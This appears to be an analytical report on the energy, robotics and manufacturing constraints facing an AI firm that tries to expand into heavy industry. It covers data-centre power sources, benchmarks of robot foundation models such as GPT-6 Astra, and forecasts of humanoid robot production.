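Power is the rate at which something uses or produces electricity, and energy is the total over time. A two-kilowatt heater uses one kilowatt-hour of energy in half an hour. A gigawatt (GW) is a million kilowatts, and a terawatt-hour (TWh) is a billion kilowatt-hours. A data centre that draws one gigawatt all year uses 8.76 TWh, because a year has 8,760 hours. Power plants have a maximum output in gigawatts but rarely produce that much all year. A gigawatt of solar panels in a sunny place produces about a quarter of a gigawatt on average.

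### How much AI and industry use

The largest AI site in November 2026 was the one Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana. Its computers could draw about 1,037 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). xAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis had 946 megawatts and OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, had 824. Cooling and other losses can add 20 to 40 per cent to these figures. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. All American AI data centres together will need around 20,000 to 30,000 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*.

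The table compares these sites with larger users of electricity. The world total comes from the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026), and the figures for countries and industries are approximate.

| User | Average power | Energy per year |
|---|---|---|
| Largest AI site, at full load | 1 GW | 9 TWh |
| The campus OpenAI has leased, at full load | 10 GW | 88 TWh |
| All the world's data centres, 2024 | 47 GW | 415 TWh |
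| American industry | 115 GW | 1,000 TWh |
| The world's aluminium smelters | 117 GW | 1,020 TWh |
| United States | 500 GW | 4,400 TWh |
| China | Over 1,140 GW | Over 10,000 TWh |
| World, 2025 | 3,260 GW | 28,600 TWh |

A firm with an industrial base the size of America's would need roughly four to six times as much electricity as all American AI uses. It would also need fuel, since electricity supplies only about a quarter of the energy that industry uses worldwide. The robots would add little. If each used 500 watts on average, ten million of them would need 5 GW. Making metals and chemicals takes much more, and one smelter producing a million tonnes of aluminium a year draws about 1.6 GW continuously.

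AI firms can also pay far more for power than heavy industry can. *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) puts the cost of a power plant for an isolated one-gigawatt data centre at about $5 billion. It estimates that selling the output of AI models can bring in $100 billion per gigawatt per year, which would pay for the plant in 20 days. OpenAI earns much less, at most about $21 billion per gigawatt per year, based on annualized third-quarter sales of $40 billion and the 1.9 GW it already had at the end of 2025. At $21 billion a year, revenue would still cover the plant in about three months.

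An aluminium smelter can't afford to pay as much for electricity as a data centre can. Smelting uses about 14 megawatt-hours per tonne, so at $150 per megawatt-hour the electricity would cost $2,100 per tonne, most of aluminium's usual price. A firm moving into heavy industry would therefore need cheap electricity as well as a lot of it, and the expensive generators it bought for its data centres might be of little use.

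### Joining the grid

Buying from the public grid takes the least capital, and a large American customer pays around $80 per megawatt-hour. But getting connected can be slow, because the utility has to check whether its lines and power stations can carry the new load, and may have to build more. Holbrook and colleagues say that connecting a data centre takes years and that new generation can easily take more than five years. The wait for a large transformer, which changes the voltage of electricity, was about two and a half years in 2025. Siemens Energy, a German manufacturer, plans to expand its transformer production by roughly half by 2030, according to Ploch (2026).

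Analysts disagree about whether America is short of electricity or only of ways to deliver it. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can’t plug in* (2026) argues that the country has enough power for its data centres but cannot get it to them. In *US Grid Constraints*, Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues (2026) expect the grid to fall so far behind demand that by 2028 more than half of each year's new data centres will generate their own power.

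Grids have spare capacity for most of the year because utilities build them for the few hours of highest demand. CFR's *America May Not Need a Massive Energy Build-Out* describes a Duke University estimate that the existing system could supply another 98 GW if the new customers gave up 0.5 per cent of their yearly consumption at the busiest times. The Duke researchers did not check whether the lines to any particular site could carry the load. An AI firm could accept these terms more easily than most customers, since it can pause training or move work elsewhere. In a smelter, the metal may freeze in the pots if the power is off for more than a few hours.

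### Generating power on site

AI companies have responded to the delays by ordering their own power plants. Holbrook and colleagues count binding orders for 75 GW of on-site generation at AI data centres, including about 20 GW ordered in the second quarter of 2026. Much less capacity is running, and they expect on-site plants to power about 3 GW of American computing hardware by the end of the year.

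Most of the early orders were for gas turbines, and manufacturers have now sold years of production in advance. According to Martucci's *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW* (2026), GE Vernova, the American market leader, had 116 GW of orders and reservations in July 2026 and was taking reservations for 2031. By November, its average price per kilowatt for the year was on course to be nearly 50 per cent higher than in 2025, according to ServerNews' *Портфолио заказаов GE Vernova достигло $197 млрд* (2026). The wait at Siemens Energy is about three years, according to EUCI.

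Factories worldwide can make about 67 GW of gas turbines a year, but orders passed 100 GW in 2025. BloombergNEF's *Global Gas Turbine Manufacturing Outlook* forecasts that capacity will reach 102 GW by 2030, while Luckow (2026), in *Global gas turbine demand enters new growth cycle*, expects it to grow by only about 30 per cent. According to BloombergNEF, the main obstacle has shifted from final assembly to the supply of heavy forgings, special alloys and turbine blades grown from a single crystal of metal. Earlier booms ended in plant closures and bankruptcies, so suppliers have reason to be careful about expanding.

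In one resale of a place in the queue, the buyer paid 16 per cent above the original price, or 46 per cent with all costs included. A firm can also buy reciprocating engines, which work like very large car engines and are less sought after by utilities. OpenAI's 1.4 GW campus in Shackelford County, Texas, will use more than five hundred of them. Their Austrian maker, INNIO, expects to raise its output from 3.5 GW a year in 2025 to around 10 GW by 2030.

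### What Colossus proves

Some people in the industry think money and on-site generation remove most of the delay, and xAI's Colossus data centres are their best evidence. xAI opened the first, in Memphis, in 122 days, partly by running gas turbines there. By February 2025, less than six months later, it had doubled the site's computing power, according to Epoch AI.

In July 2025, an xAI affiliate bought a former power-plant site in Mississippi to supply Colossus 2, a data centre just across the border in Tennessee. Mississippi let the site's turbines run for up to 12 months without an air permit because they were "temporary", and in March 2026 it approved a permanent 1.2 GW plant with 41 turbines. By November, 16 months after the purchase, the data centre could draw nearly a gigawatt, whereas a utility might have spent that long studying the connection.

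This is strong evidence that a rich firm can get its first gigawatt quickly, but weaker evidence about the next hundred gigawatts, since xAI bought its turbines before the rest of the industry was competing for them, and opponents are challenging Mississippi's exemption in federal court. Even at the first site, the chips' power draw jumped by 10 to 20 megawatts several times a second, which can wear out a turbine's shaft, so xAI had to install 150 megawatts of batteries to smooth the load.

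Project Jupiter, a 2.45 GW plant in New Mexico for a data centre that Oracle will run for OpenAI, has gone much less smoothly. The developers first planned turbines whose permitted emissions would be just below the 250 tons a year that trigger a full federal review. After 7,155 public comments and a decision to hold a hearing, they withdrew the applications in April 2026 and switched to fuel cells, which make electricity from gas without burning it. The state's supreme court halted the new permit proceeding in August. The gas pipeline was due to start operating that month but still had no approved route, and Holbrook and colleagues expect the first gas in April or May 2027. More money would not have solved any of these problems quickly.

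Permits are a poor guide to whether a power plant will be built. One Texas applicant paid a $900 fee and got permission for a 560-megawatt fuel-cell plant within a month. Fuel contracts are a better guide. The Nexus Hubbard campus, also in Texas, has applied for permission to run 5,230 megawatts of generators but has contracted enough gas for only about 750 megawatts.

### Solar, nuclear and orbit

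Solar farms are quick to build and need no fuel, which is why the investment bank Lazard expects wind, solar and storage to provide most new American capacity in the near term. Utility Dive reports Lazard's 2026 estimates of a plant's lifetime cost divided by its lifetime output: $40–98 per megawatt-hour for solar, $51–129 for an efficient gas plant and $175–255 for nuclear. Adding batteries raises the lowest solar figure to $61, according to TaiyangNews' *Lazard*, but those batteries usually provide only a few hours of storage. A data centre running on solar alone would need enough batteries to last the night and extra panels for cloudy weeks.

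The largest test so far is a small one in Nevada, where the developer Crusoe runs a data centre on 12 megawatts of solar panels and used car batteries, with the grid as backup. The data centre had power 99.2 per cent of the time over seven months. Over a year, that would mean about 70 hours without power, compared with about six for an average American grid connection. Supply is also a political problem for an American firm, because China makes more than 80 per cent of the world's solar panels and most of its batteries.

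Nuclear plants run day and night but take the longest to build. The last two reactors completed in the United States, at Vogtle in Georgia, took about eleven years to build and cost around $35 billion for 2.2 GW. China builds reactors in five or six years. A firm could get power sooner by reopening a closed plant, as Microsoft is paying to do at Three Mile Island, but very few closed reactors are in good enough condition to restart.

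SpaceX proposes to avoid the grid by putting data centres in orbit, where solar panels can stay in sunlight almost all the time. When it bought xAI in February 2026, it described launching a million tonnes of satellites a year, each tonne carrying 100 kilowatts of computing, which would add 100 GW annually. All the world's rockets carried roughly 3,000 tonnes in 2025. Google, which plans to launch two test satellites in 2027, has calculated that launch prices would have to fall to about $200 per kilogram for orbital data centres to compete with those on the ground. Prices are now well above $1,000 per kilogram. Orbital power would also be useful only for computing, not for industrial processes such as aluminium smelting.

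| Source | Lead time in 2026 | Cost | Scarce part | Yearly supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | Several years, over five with new plants | About $80 per MWh | Transformers, lines | About 19 GW on average from new American plants |
| Gas on site | Three to five years for large turbines, less for engines | About $5 billion per GW | Turbine parts, permits, pipelines | 67 GW of turbines |
| Solar with batteries | One to two years after permits | From $61 per MWh with a few hours' storage | Land, imported equipment | 650 GW of panels, 2,000 GWh of batteries |
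| Nuclear | Six to eleven years | $175–255 per MWh | Experienced builders, licences | About 7 GW |
| Orbit | No large site exists | Over $1 trillion to launch 100 GW | Launches | About 3,000 tonnes |

The grid figure is based on the record 86 GW of capacity that American companies planned to add in 2026, according to Live in the Future's *America Is Adding 86 Gigawatts of Power This Year* (2026). Most of that capacity is solar panels, which work only by day, and batteries, which store electricity but don't generate it.

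### A firm that wants 100 gigawatts

A firm that wanted 100 GW of its own, available day and night, would need 876 TWh a year, about a fifth of what the United States generates. That equals all the extra demand that Goldman Sachs' *Bridging the Gap* says AI data centres could create worldwide by 2030.

The table shows how long each route would take at present manufacturing rates, once deliveries began. The figures include 20 per cent spare capacity for gas, and 10 per cent for nuclear because reactors stop for refuelling. Solar needs about 450 GW of panels to deliver 100 GW on average after battery losses, plus 1,600 gigawatt-hours (GWh) of batteries to last sixteen hours without sun.

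| Route | What the firm needs | Time if it took all the supply | Time if it took a fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| New American grid supply | 100 GW on average | 5 years | 26 years |
| Gas turbines | 120 GW | 1.8 years | 9 years |
| Solar with batteries | 450 GW of panels, 1,600 GWh of batteries | 10 months | 4 years |
| Nuclear | 110 GW | 16 years | 79 years |
| Orbit | 1 million tonnes | Over 300 years | Over 1,600 years |

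A fifth of world output would be an extraordinary share for one buyer. The firm would also have to wait for gas turbines. If deliveries began in 2031 and it took a fifth of the 102 GW that BloombergNEF expects factories to make each year by then, it would have all the turbines it needs at the end of 2036. The power plants would cost about $500 billion, more than four years of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined sales at their current rate. If the plants used as much gas per unit of electricity as the Nexus Hubbard engines, they would burn 20 billion cubic feet a day, nearly a fifth of American production.

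Construction workers would be easier to find than turbines. At the peak of construction, a large gas plant employs about one worker for every two megawatts, so building 20 GW at once would take around 10,000 people. But a few trades are very small. For example, the country has only 10,200 boilermakers, who assemble the high-pressure parts of the most efficient plants.

Solar looks much faster because the world already makes so many panels and batteries. At $1 per watt for panels and $200 per kilowatt-hour for batteries, the equipment and installation would cost about $770 billion. The panels would cover perhaps 8,000 square kilometres, a little less than Puerto Rico. Their capacity would be about ten times the solar capacity that American companies planned to add in 2026. Land, permits and import rules would probably limit the firm before panel and battery production did. The firm would also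 need gas engines or a grid connection for long spells of bad weather.

Combining solar panels and batteries with gas turbines would work best. If the firm could begin taking a fifth of the world's panels and batteries in 2028, it would have about 75 GW by the end of 2030, and its first turbines could help supply the rest in 2031. With present factories, getting enough electricity would take about five years at best, and ten seems more likely. The firm's AI could help by designing turbines that need fewer scarce parts, or by finding sites where the grid has spare capacity. The firm might also need less power if its chips and models became more efficient, though AI firms have so far used such savings to run more AI.

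### Why electricity would grow more slowly than robots

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Damon Binder (2026), a researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, models how a whole economy might expand if AI could do all human work. The model divides the economy into 71 sectors and uses US government tables from 2017 that record what each industry buys from the others. An imaginary planner chooses how much of each sector's output people consume and how much goes into new machines and plants. In the model, electricity generation doubles in about four years and again in another two. Robot production goes from almost nothing to tens of millions of units within a few years.

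Binder gives two reasons for the difference: electricity is already a large part of the economy, and expanding it takes a lot of capital. An industry that makes a thousand robots a year can double its output with one more small factory, but doubling American electricity means matching all the existing capacity that now generates 4,400 TWh a year. Growth speeds up later because the machines and robots made in the first few years build the next power plants.

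Doubling in four years would still be extremely fast. The IEA expects world electricity demand to grow by 3.6 per cent in 2026, a rate that would double it in about 20 years. Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030* reports an IEA forecast of nearly 2 per cent a year for the United States, which would double demand there in about 35 years. To double in four years, the country would have to add about 125 GW of average output every year, more than six times what it planned to add in 2026.

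China has come fairly close to that pace. It connected 429 GW of new capacity in 2024, 83 per cent of it wind and solar, according to an analyst cited in the Delaware Valley Journal. After allowing for nights and calm weather, that capacity would supply perhaps 90 GW on average. So an economy can build power plants nearly as fast as the model requires, at least if it has factories and a workforce like China's.

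The model leaves out delays from county boards and courts, so a real country would probably take longer than four years at first. But the model is based on 2017 technology, and solar panels and batteries have become much cheaper since then.

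## Whether robots can do the physical work

Building power plants, fabs and factories takes people who can lift, weld, wire and repair things. AI could direct the people who already do this work, but a firm that wanted to grow faster than the supply of workers would need robots. Factories have used robot arms since the 1960s, mostly to repeat preprogrammed movements, such as welding the same joint on every car. Expanding a whole industry without human labour would take robots that can also do jobs they haven't been programmed to do.

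### What a robot has to do

A robot that replaces a worn pump needs perception to recognise the pump and its bolts, perhaps in bad light. It needs planning to put the steps in the right order, such as closing the valve before loosening anything. It needs fine control to free a tight bolt without breaking it, and hands that can reach the bolt and hold a spanner. If the next pump is a different model in another building, the robot also needs transfer, the ability to cope with objects, places and tasks it was not trained on.

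Language models could plan a robot's tasks before they could control its movements. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes SayCan, a 2022 Google system that used a language model to break the job of cleaning up a spill into steps such as fetching a rag, but relied on other software to move the robot. Fine control is harder partly because it has to be fast. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) estimates that controlling a legged robot's joints in real time takes about 83 commands a second. The language models tested in that paper could give one every 2.5 to 5 seconds.

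### How robot foundation models learn

A robot foundation model is a large AI model that learns from a broad range of data before its developers adapt it to particular jobs. The best-known type, the vision-language-action model, takes in camera images and a written instruction and produces movements. Google built the first in 2023 by taking a language model that could already interpret images and training it on 130,000 robot demonstrations to output the position and rotation of the robot's gripper. The largest version ran on four AI chips outside the robot and gave only one to three commands a second.

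To make demonstrations, a person operates the robot remotely and performs the same task hundreds of times, as Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* explains. Newer models learn to produce a whole sequence of movements at once. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ScaleVLA*, use a method called flow matching, which blends the recorded movements A with random noise N:

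M = (1 − t) × N + t × A

The blend M is pure noise when t is 0 and the original demonstration when t is 1. The model receives the blend, the images, the instruction and the robot's current position, and learns to predict A − N, the direction from the noise to the demonstration. To control a robot, it starts from fresh noise and takes four steps in the direction it predicts. In one simulated test, this produces 16 small movements, and the robot makes eight of them before the model receives new images.

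Other companies rely on different data. The robot maker 1X starts from models that have learned to generate video, and Skild AI trains its models in simulation on many types of robot. All these developers hope that broad training will reduce the number of demonstrations each new job needs.

### What robots could do in February 2026

In *Where Autonomy Works*, Rivière and Denain (2026) assessed robots for Epoch AI on a five-level scale. At the lowest level, "early research," robots have done only fragments of a task. At "significant limits in lab," they have shown individual skills under severe constraints, and at "validated in lab," they have most of the required skills in controlled settings. At "pilot deployment," they are in real use in a limited area or role. At the highest level, "production deployment," they are in commercial use with proven economic value.

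| Task | Level | Success rate | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connect cables inside a PC case | Significant limits in lab | 100% with four rigid plugs in the open; nobody had tried the full task | 27 seconds per plug |
| Assemble unfamiliar IKEA furniture | Early research | No complete attempt | Unknown |
| Insert keys and other small objects | Significant limits in lab | About 52% across a set of tasks that included using a key; 83% for threading shoelaces | 3–5 times slower than a person |
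| Sort parcels on a conveyor belt | Validated in lab | About 95% over one hour | 4 times slower |
| Pick varied items in a warehouse | Production deployment | Over 99% | Close to a person's |

The furniture robot could hold planks in position, but a person drove all the screws. Factories may have been ahead of the published research in handling cables. The Chinese battery maker CATL claimed that its humanoids plugged flexible cables into battery packs at human speed with 99 per cent reliability.

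Robots were typically 3 to 10 times slower than people. Rivière and Denain did not consider this the main obstacle, because a robot can work 20 hours a day. In that time, a robot that takes three times as long per item finishes 83 per cent as many items as a person does in an eight-hour shift. One that takes ten times as long finishes only 25 per cent as many, and would also hold up everyone else on an assembly line.

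The main gap identified was transfer, the ability to apply training to new tasks and places. Most demonstrations showed a robot doing a task it had trained for, in the place where it had trained. One robot lined up a key without looking at the keyhole, which suggests that it had learned to open that particular lock. The main exceptions were robots folding laundry and tidying bedrooms in homes that were new to them.

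### What changed later in the year

General-purpose AI models became much better at controlling robots directly. In July, Berman and colleagues reported that language models directly controlling a simulated arm completed between 0 and 5.5 per cent of kitchen tasks. In September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which briefly topped a robot-control ranking, ahead of specialised models, although OpenAI had not built it for robots.

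The robotics company XDOF then tested Astra on 16 tasks with a real two-armed robot that had no sense of touch, repeating each task 30 times. Astra succeeded 19.6 per cent of the time, and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 41.2 per cent two months later, according to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026). Success at picking up bread with tongs rose from 10 to 90 per cent. The newer model also unfolded a T-shirt, which other models had failed to do in 143 attempts.

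Performance still varies greatly between tasks. Astra put a block in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts but fitted a round puzzle piece in only 2 of 20, according to 虎嗅网's *Astra冲击波与具身行业的50天* (2026). *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) also found that Astra works better when it specifies where the gripper should go than when it sets the angle of each joint.

Astra is far too slow for most factory work. GPT-6.2 Astra takes about 10 seconds per decision, so it could make three decisions in the 37 seconds that a BMW production line allows for loading a part. In one simulation by the Chinese robot maker Galbot, 30 seconds of movement took nearly three hours, because it required 250 decisions averaging 40 seconds each (Galbot, 2026, *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies*). Astra is also expensive. In a test by the data company Toloka, it selected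 the right object 90 per cent of the time, against 30 per cent for conventional control software, but each attempt cost about $5 (Toropov, 2026, *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*). For comparison, 37 seconds of work on the BMW line would cost 31 cents if a worker cost $30 an hour.

Developers are already finding ways to avoid the delay. Yu and colleagues took a general model with 552 billion parameters and trained a much smaller model to turn its internal representations into movements, without waiting for it to reason in words. In simulation, the combined system produced a sequence of movements in about a fifth of a second. With 10 demonstrations per task, it slightly outperformed a system built on a 2-billion-parameter model that was given 50.

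On a real robot, the large system plugged in a phone charger in 9 of 10 trials, and the small one in 4 of 10. When the researchers moved the charger or socket outside the usual training positions, the large system succeeded in 8 of 15 trials. Another system, whose smaller model had trained on a lot of robot data, succeeded in 8 of 10 trials with the usual positions and 7 of 15 with the new ones. With so few trials, it is unclear whether general knowledge is more useful than robot experience, but general knowledge seems able to replace a good deal of that experience.

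Robots have also improved in unfamiliar homes. The American company Figure says its humanoids completed 56 per cent of trials in 30 homes they had never seen, compared with 9 per cent for a version trained without its data on human behaviour (Salvador, 2026, *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*). In April, Stanford's AI Index had put the failure rate for household tasks at about 88 per cent (Ticong, 2026, *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate*). The two tests differ too much to show how much robots improved. Still, the February finding that robots rarely transferred skills to new settings is now out of date. Reliability is the larger problem, because a factory cannot use a robot that fails half the time.

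Robot deployments have changed less than test scores. The logistics company GXO plans to put up to 1,000 humanoids in its warehouses over four years, but only if trials succeed, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026). Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) describes Chinese factories testing humanoids on tasks such as separating pieces of slippery fabric. Amazon unveiled a system of robot arms called Blue Jay in October 2025 and had stopped using it by the following February, according to an update to Greenawalt's *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna* (2025).

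### Bad brains or bad bodies

How much an AI lead would help depends on whether software or hardware limits robots more. Binder argues that hardware is not the limit. People have handled radioactive material with remote-controlled machines since the late 1940s, and later used such machines to build underwater structures and perform surgery. Amputees have farmed and welded with simple split hooks that have no sense of touch. If a machine can do skilled work when a person controls it, it should be able to do the same work when an equally competent AI controls it.

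Binder adds that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate a robot, because jobs such as mechanical engineering and animation require spatial reasoning, physical prediction and real-time control. This argument is less convincing, because a slipping part must be caught within a fraction of a second, while an engineer can spend an afternoon on a drawing. Astra can often work out the right movement but may still be too slow to use it. However, making a model faster is a software problem, and a firm with a cognitive lead would be well placed to solve it.

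The way robots learn also supports Binder's view. When a person demonstrates a task by operating a robot remotely, they show that the robot's body can do it. The creator of a set of robot challenges told Scientific American that using a key had seemed to require a sense of force. The start-up Physical Intelligence got a robot to do it with cameras alone, after training on more demonstrations.

In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra of METR and the journalist Timothy B. Lee debate whether humanoid robots have "bad bodies" or "bad brains". Cotra thinks the brains are the bigger problem. Lee points out that human hands have many touch sensors and can heal, while a robot might work for a week before a motor in its elbow wears out. He also cites Starship's delivery robot, a simple box on wheels that already worked well six years earlier. Starship has grown a lot since then, but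 its robots are still not everywhere, and Lee suspects that repairs, human support and thin profit margins are part of the reason.

Remote-controlled machines show that robots can do skilled work, but not that they can do it as cheaply as a person. Organisations mostly used these machines where people could not go, so they could tolerate high costs and slow work.

The two also disagree about how long the remaining work will take. Cotra thinks it more likely than not that within ten years AI systems could maintain and expand themselves without human labour. Lee's median estimate is 50 years. A firm could become an industrial power long before that point, because it could employ people for the jobs its robots could not do.

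Some robotics founders expect AI companies to face the same physical work as everyone else. In *当GPT-6 能让机器人拿起筷子* (澎湃新闻, 2026), Wang Qian of X Square Robot said that companies such as OpenAI would still have to collect physical data, build simulations and deal with hardware. Another founder, Xu Huazhe, called complex physical contact the robotics companies' last stronghold. In Xu's tests, Astra could pick up chopsticks but could not use them to move things. Robotics companies may not hold it for long, since Astra's successor was tying knots within about two months.

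Better AI would reduce the number of physical trials needed. In *Robot Manipulation with GPT-6-Astra* (2026), experience from a simulation cut the average time a real robot took to press a lift button by about half, although the study included only 12 real trials. Firms can also run trials in parallel. To be 95 per cent confident that a robot fails less than once in 1,000 attempts, a firm needs about 3,000 attempts in a row without a failure. A hundred robots doing a 37-second job could complete these attempts in about 20 minutes.

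Testing for wear takes longer. If a joint has to last 10,000 hours, a full-length test takes nearly 14 months, however many robots the firm has. Engineers can speed up the test with heavier loads or higher temperatures, but the faster test may miss faults that develop slowly. A cognitive lead would therefore help most with control and transfer, and less with proving that a new robot is durable. A firm could start using robots before it knew how long they would last, but it would risk having to replace the same faulty part in all of them.

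### Why factories are easier than homes and building sites

A factory can arrange the work to suit its robots. A robot doesn't have to search for parts if a tray delivers each one in the same position, and it may need only one hand if a clamp holds the part still. Binder suggests mounting tools directly on robot arms instead of making robots grip tools designed for people. Lee suggests giving machines bigger knobs, so that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could still do most tasks.

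Amazon's Vulcan, the clearest success in warehouse picking, works in a setting arranged to suit it. It is a fixed arm in an area without people, and it calls for help when it cannot handle an item. A home is harder to control because its owners move the furniture and buy new pans, and a building site changes every day as the work proceeds.

This is awkward for a firm that wants to expand quickly, because it has to build its factories and power plants before robots can work in them. Builders can move some of the work indoors, as they already do when they assemble a fab's piping on racks, but someone still has to dig the foundations and connect the racks on site. Repairs are also difficult for robots, because machines break in ways their designers did not expect. Construction and maintenance will probably need people for longer than assembly will, which makes AI-directed human labour useful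 even to a firm with good robots.

### Tests that would settle the matter

The simplest way to tell whether a robot is limited by its software or its hardware is to have a skilled person operate the same robot remotely. If the person can do a job that the AI cannot, the problem is the software. If neither can, the robot probably needs better hands or sensors.

A harder test would have a robot assemble a machine it had never seen, using the manual and ordinary tools, in an unprepared room and without remote help. The finished machine would have to work. The cost should include computing, breakages and the labor of anyone who resets the robot. A mechanic who charges $30 an hour would cost $120 if the job took four hours. 虎嗅网 describes a trial in which Astra also took four hours and cost $55, but for the much simpler task of putting a pen in a pen holder.

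Developers can prepare for a known test, so an outsider should choose the equipment on the day of the test and publish every attempt. Even independent rankings can go wrong. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* describes one that relied on volunteers to compare robot models, and some teams often didn't finish their assigned evaluations.

Repair would be the most useful test. The robot would have to find and fix the fault in a broken machine. A second test would measure how long the robot could keep doing such work before it broke down. If robots could repair other robots more cheaply than human technicians can, Lee's objection about worn-out elbows would be much weaker.

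## How fast robots could be produced

A firm whose software passed these tests would also need enough robots to run it on, and few exist so far. Manufacturers shipped more than 38,000 humanoids in the first nine months of 2026, over 16,000 of them in the third quarter, according to DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026). At the third-quarter rate, manufacturers worldwide would ship about 64,000 a year. A large car factory makes that many vehicles in two or three months.

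### Who makes humanoids, and who buys them

Estimates of humanoid robot shipments in the first half of 2026 differ by a factor of two. The research firm Smart Analytics Global counted about 19,100 worldwide, according to TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share*. Counterpoint Research (2026) counted more than 22,000. IDC, another research firm, counted nearly 25,000, according to Koetsier (2026) in *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share*. Two Chinese industry bodies gave higher figures for Chinese makers alone. One reported over 30,000, according to ChinaTechNews (2026), and the other over 40,000, according to Tao and Zhang (2026) in *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units*.

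Some of the disagreement comes from counting robots at different stages. In 2025 the Chinese maker Unitree built 5,716 humanoids, shipped 5,511 and booked sales of 5,215, according to 廖 (2026), in *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*. These figures differ by only about 10 per cent, so the stage of counting cannot explain one body's figure of 40,000, for which it did not disclose its method. Definitions also differ. Morgan Stanley's forecasts leave out prototypes and robots that companies make for their own use, while IDC includes designs that are only partly human in shape.

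The industry body's total of 40,000 looks too high given the figures for individual companies. The three research firms estimate that the two largest makers, AgiBot and Unitree, together shipped between 13,600 and 16,700 robots. To reach 40,000, the smaller Chinese makers would have had to ship more than 23,000, yet Counterpoint Research estimates that the third-largest, Galbot, shipped about 1,100. The industry body may have included small educational machines or robots that had not reached a customer. A total of 20,000 to 25,000 seems more likely.

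The figures of 78 and 97 per cent for China's share are easier to reconcile, because the first is the share of humanoids bought by Chinese customers and the second is the share made by Chinese companies. IDC puts the share bought at about 78 per cent and the share made at 95 per cent, while Smart Analytics Global puts them at over 85 and over 97 per cent.

A Western AI firm in a hurry would probably have to buy Chinese robots or Chinese parts, and the Chinese government could stop either sale. Figure, Tesla and Agility, the best-known American makers, each shipped only a few hundred humanoids in 2025, while China's AgiBot shipped about 5,100, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *China now builds almost every humanoid robot shipped worldwide*. An American maker would have to double its annual shipments about four times to match that. More than half of the hundred main suppliers of parts such as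 motors, gears and 3D cameras are also Chinese, and China makes most of the rare-earth magnets in the motors.

### Epoch AI's estimate

In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) ask what would happen if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work. They assume ordinary human engineers and managers run the expansion, and leave out robots that help build other robots. A firm with a large cognitive lead might therefore do better than they expect.

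They start from output in 2025:

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Recent doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (robot dogs) | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |

The humanoid trend is the least reliable, because output started from almost nothing and most buyers want the robots for research or publicity. If output kept doubling every six months, the world would make about 75 million humanoids in 2031. Growth has already slowed a little. Counterpoint Research expects shipments of just over 50,000 in 2026, about 3.1 times as many as in 2025, or a doubling time of just over seven months. At that pace, production would reach about 14 million in 2031.

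To estimate how much a surge in demand could speed up production, Denain and Rivière compare yearly growth before and after past shocks. In the table, a multiplier of 2 means output doubled in a year.

| Case | Yearly multiplier before | Yearly multiplier after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| American fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| American tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
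| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
| American synthetic rubber, Second World War | 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.7 |
| First-person-view drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |
| American and European artillery shells, war in Ukraine | 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

The study treats a ratio of 1.4 to 2.2 as typical of the most comparable cases. Quadruped output, for example, now grows about 2.3-fold a year. Multiplying that by the ratio gives 3.2- to 5.1-fold growth a year, or a doubling every five to seven months. The low figure for drones is puzzling, since the study also reports that drone production started in small workshops and passed 2 million a year. Rubber grew fastest, but the United States still needed four years to build that industry from almost nothing, even with wartime powers and government money.

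Denain and Rivière then suppose that the surge comes at the end of 2027, when the world is making 200,000 humanoids a year. The industry is roughly on course for this, since it would need to double output about every ten months from its third-quarter rate. Three years of growth at the accelerated rates would bring production to 10 to 30 million a year.

The final estimate is lower because factories and parts take time. In China, a new factory usually takes ten to twelve months, but it can take as little as six to nine. Tesla's Shanghai car plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. In most Western countries, a comparable plant takes two years or more. Much of the first year after the surge would therefore go into building factories, leaving the industry only about two years of rapid growth before the end of 2030.

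### Why a small set of gears matters

The precision reducer, the gears between a motor and a joint, is the part most likely to run short. Electric motors spin fast with little turning force, or torque, but a robot's joints need to turn slowly with a lot of it. If a motor turns 3,000 times a minute with a torque of one newton metre, a 100-to-1 reducer turns the joint 30 times a minute with nearly 100 newton metres, after some loss to friction. The gears also have to fit together closely. With a tenth of a degree of play in the shoulder, the hand at the end of a 70-centimetre arm can be more than a millimetre out of place.

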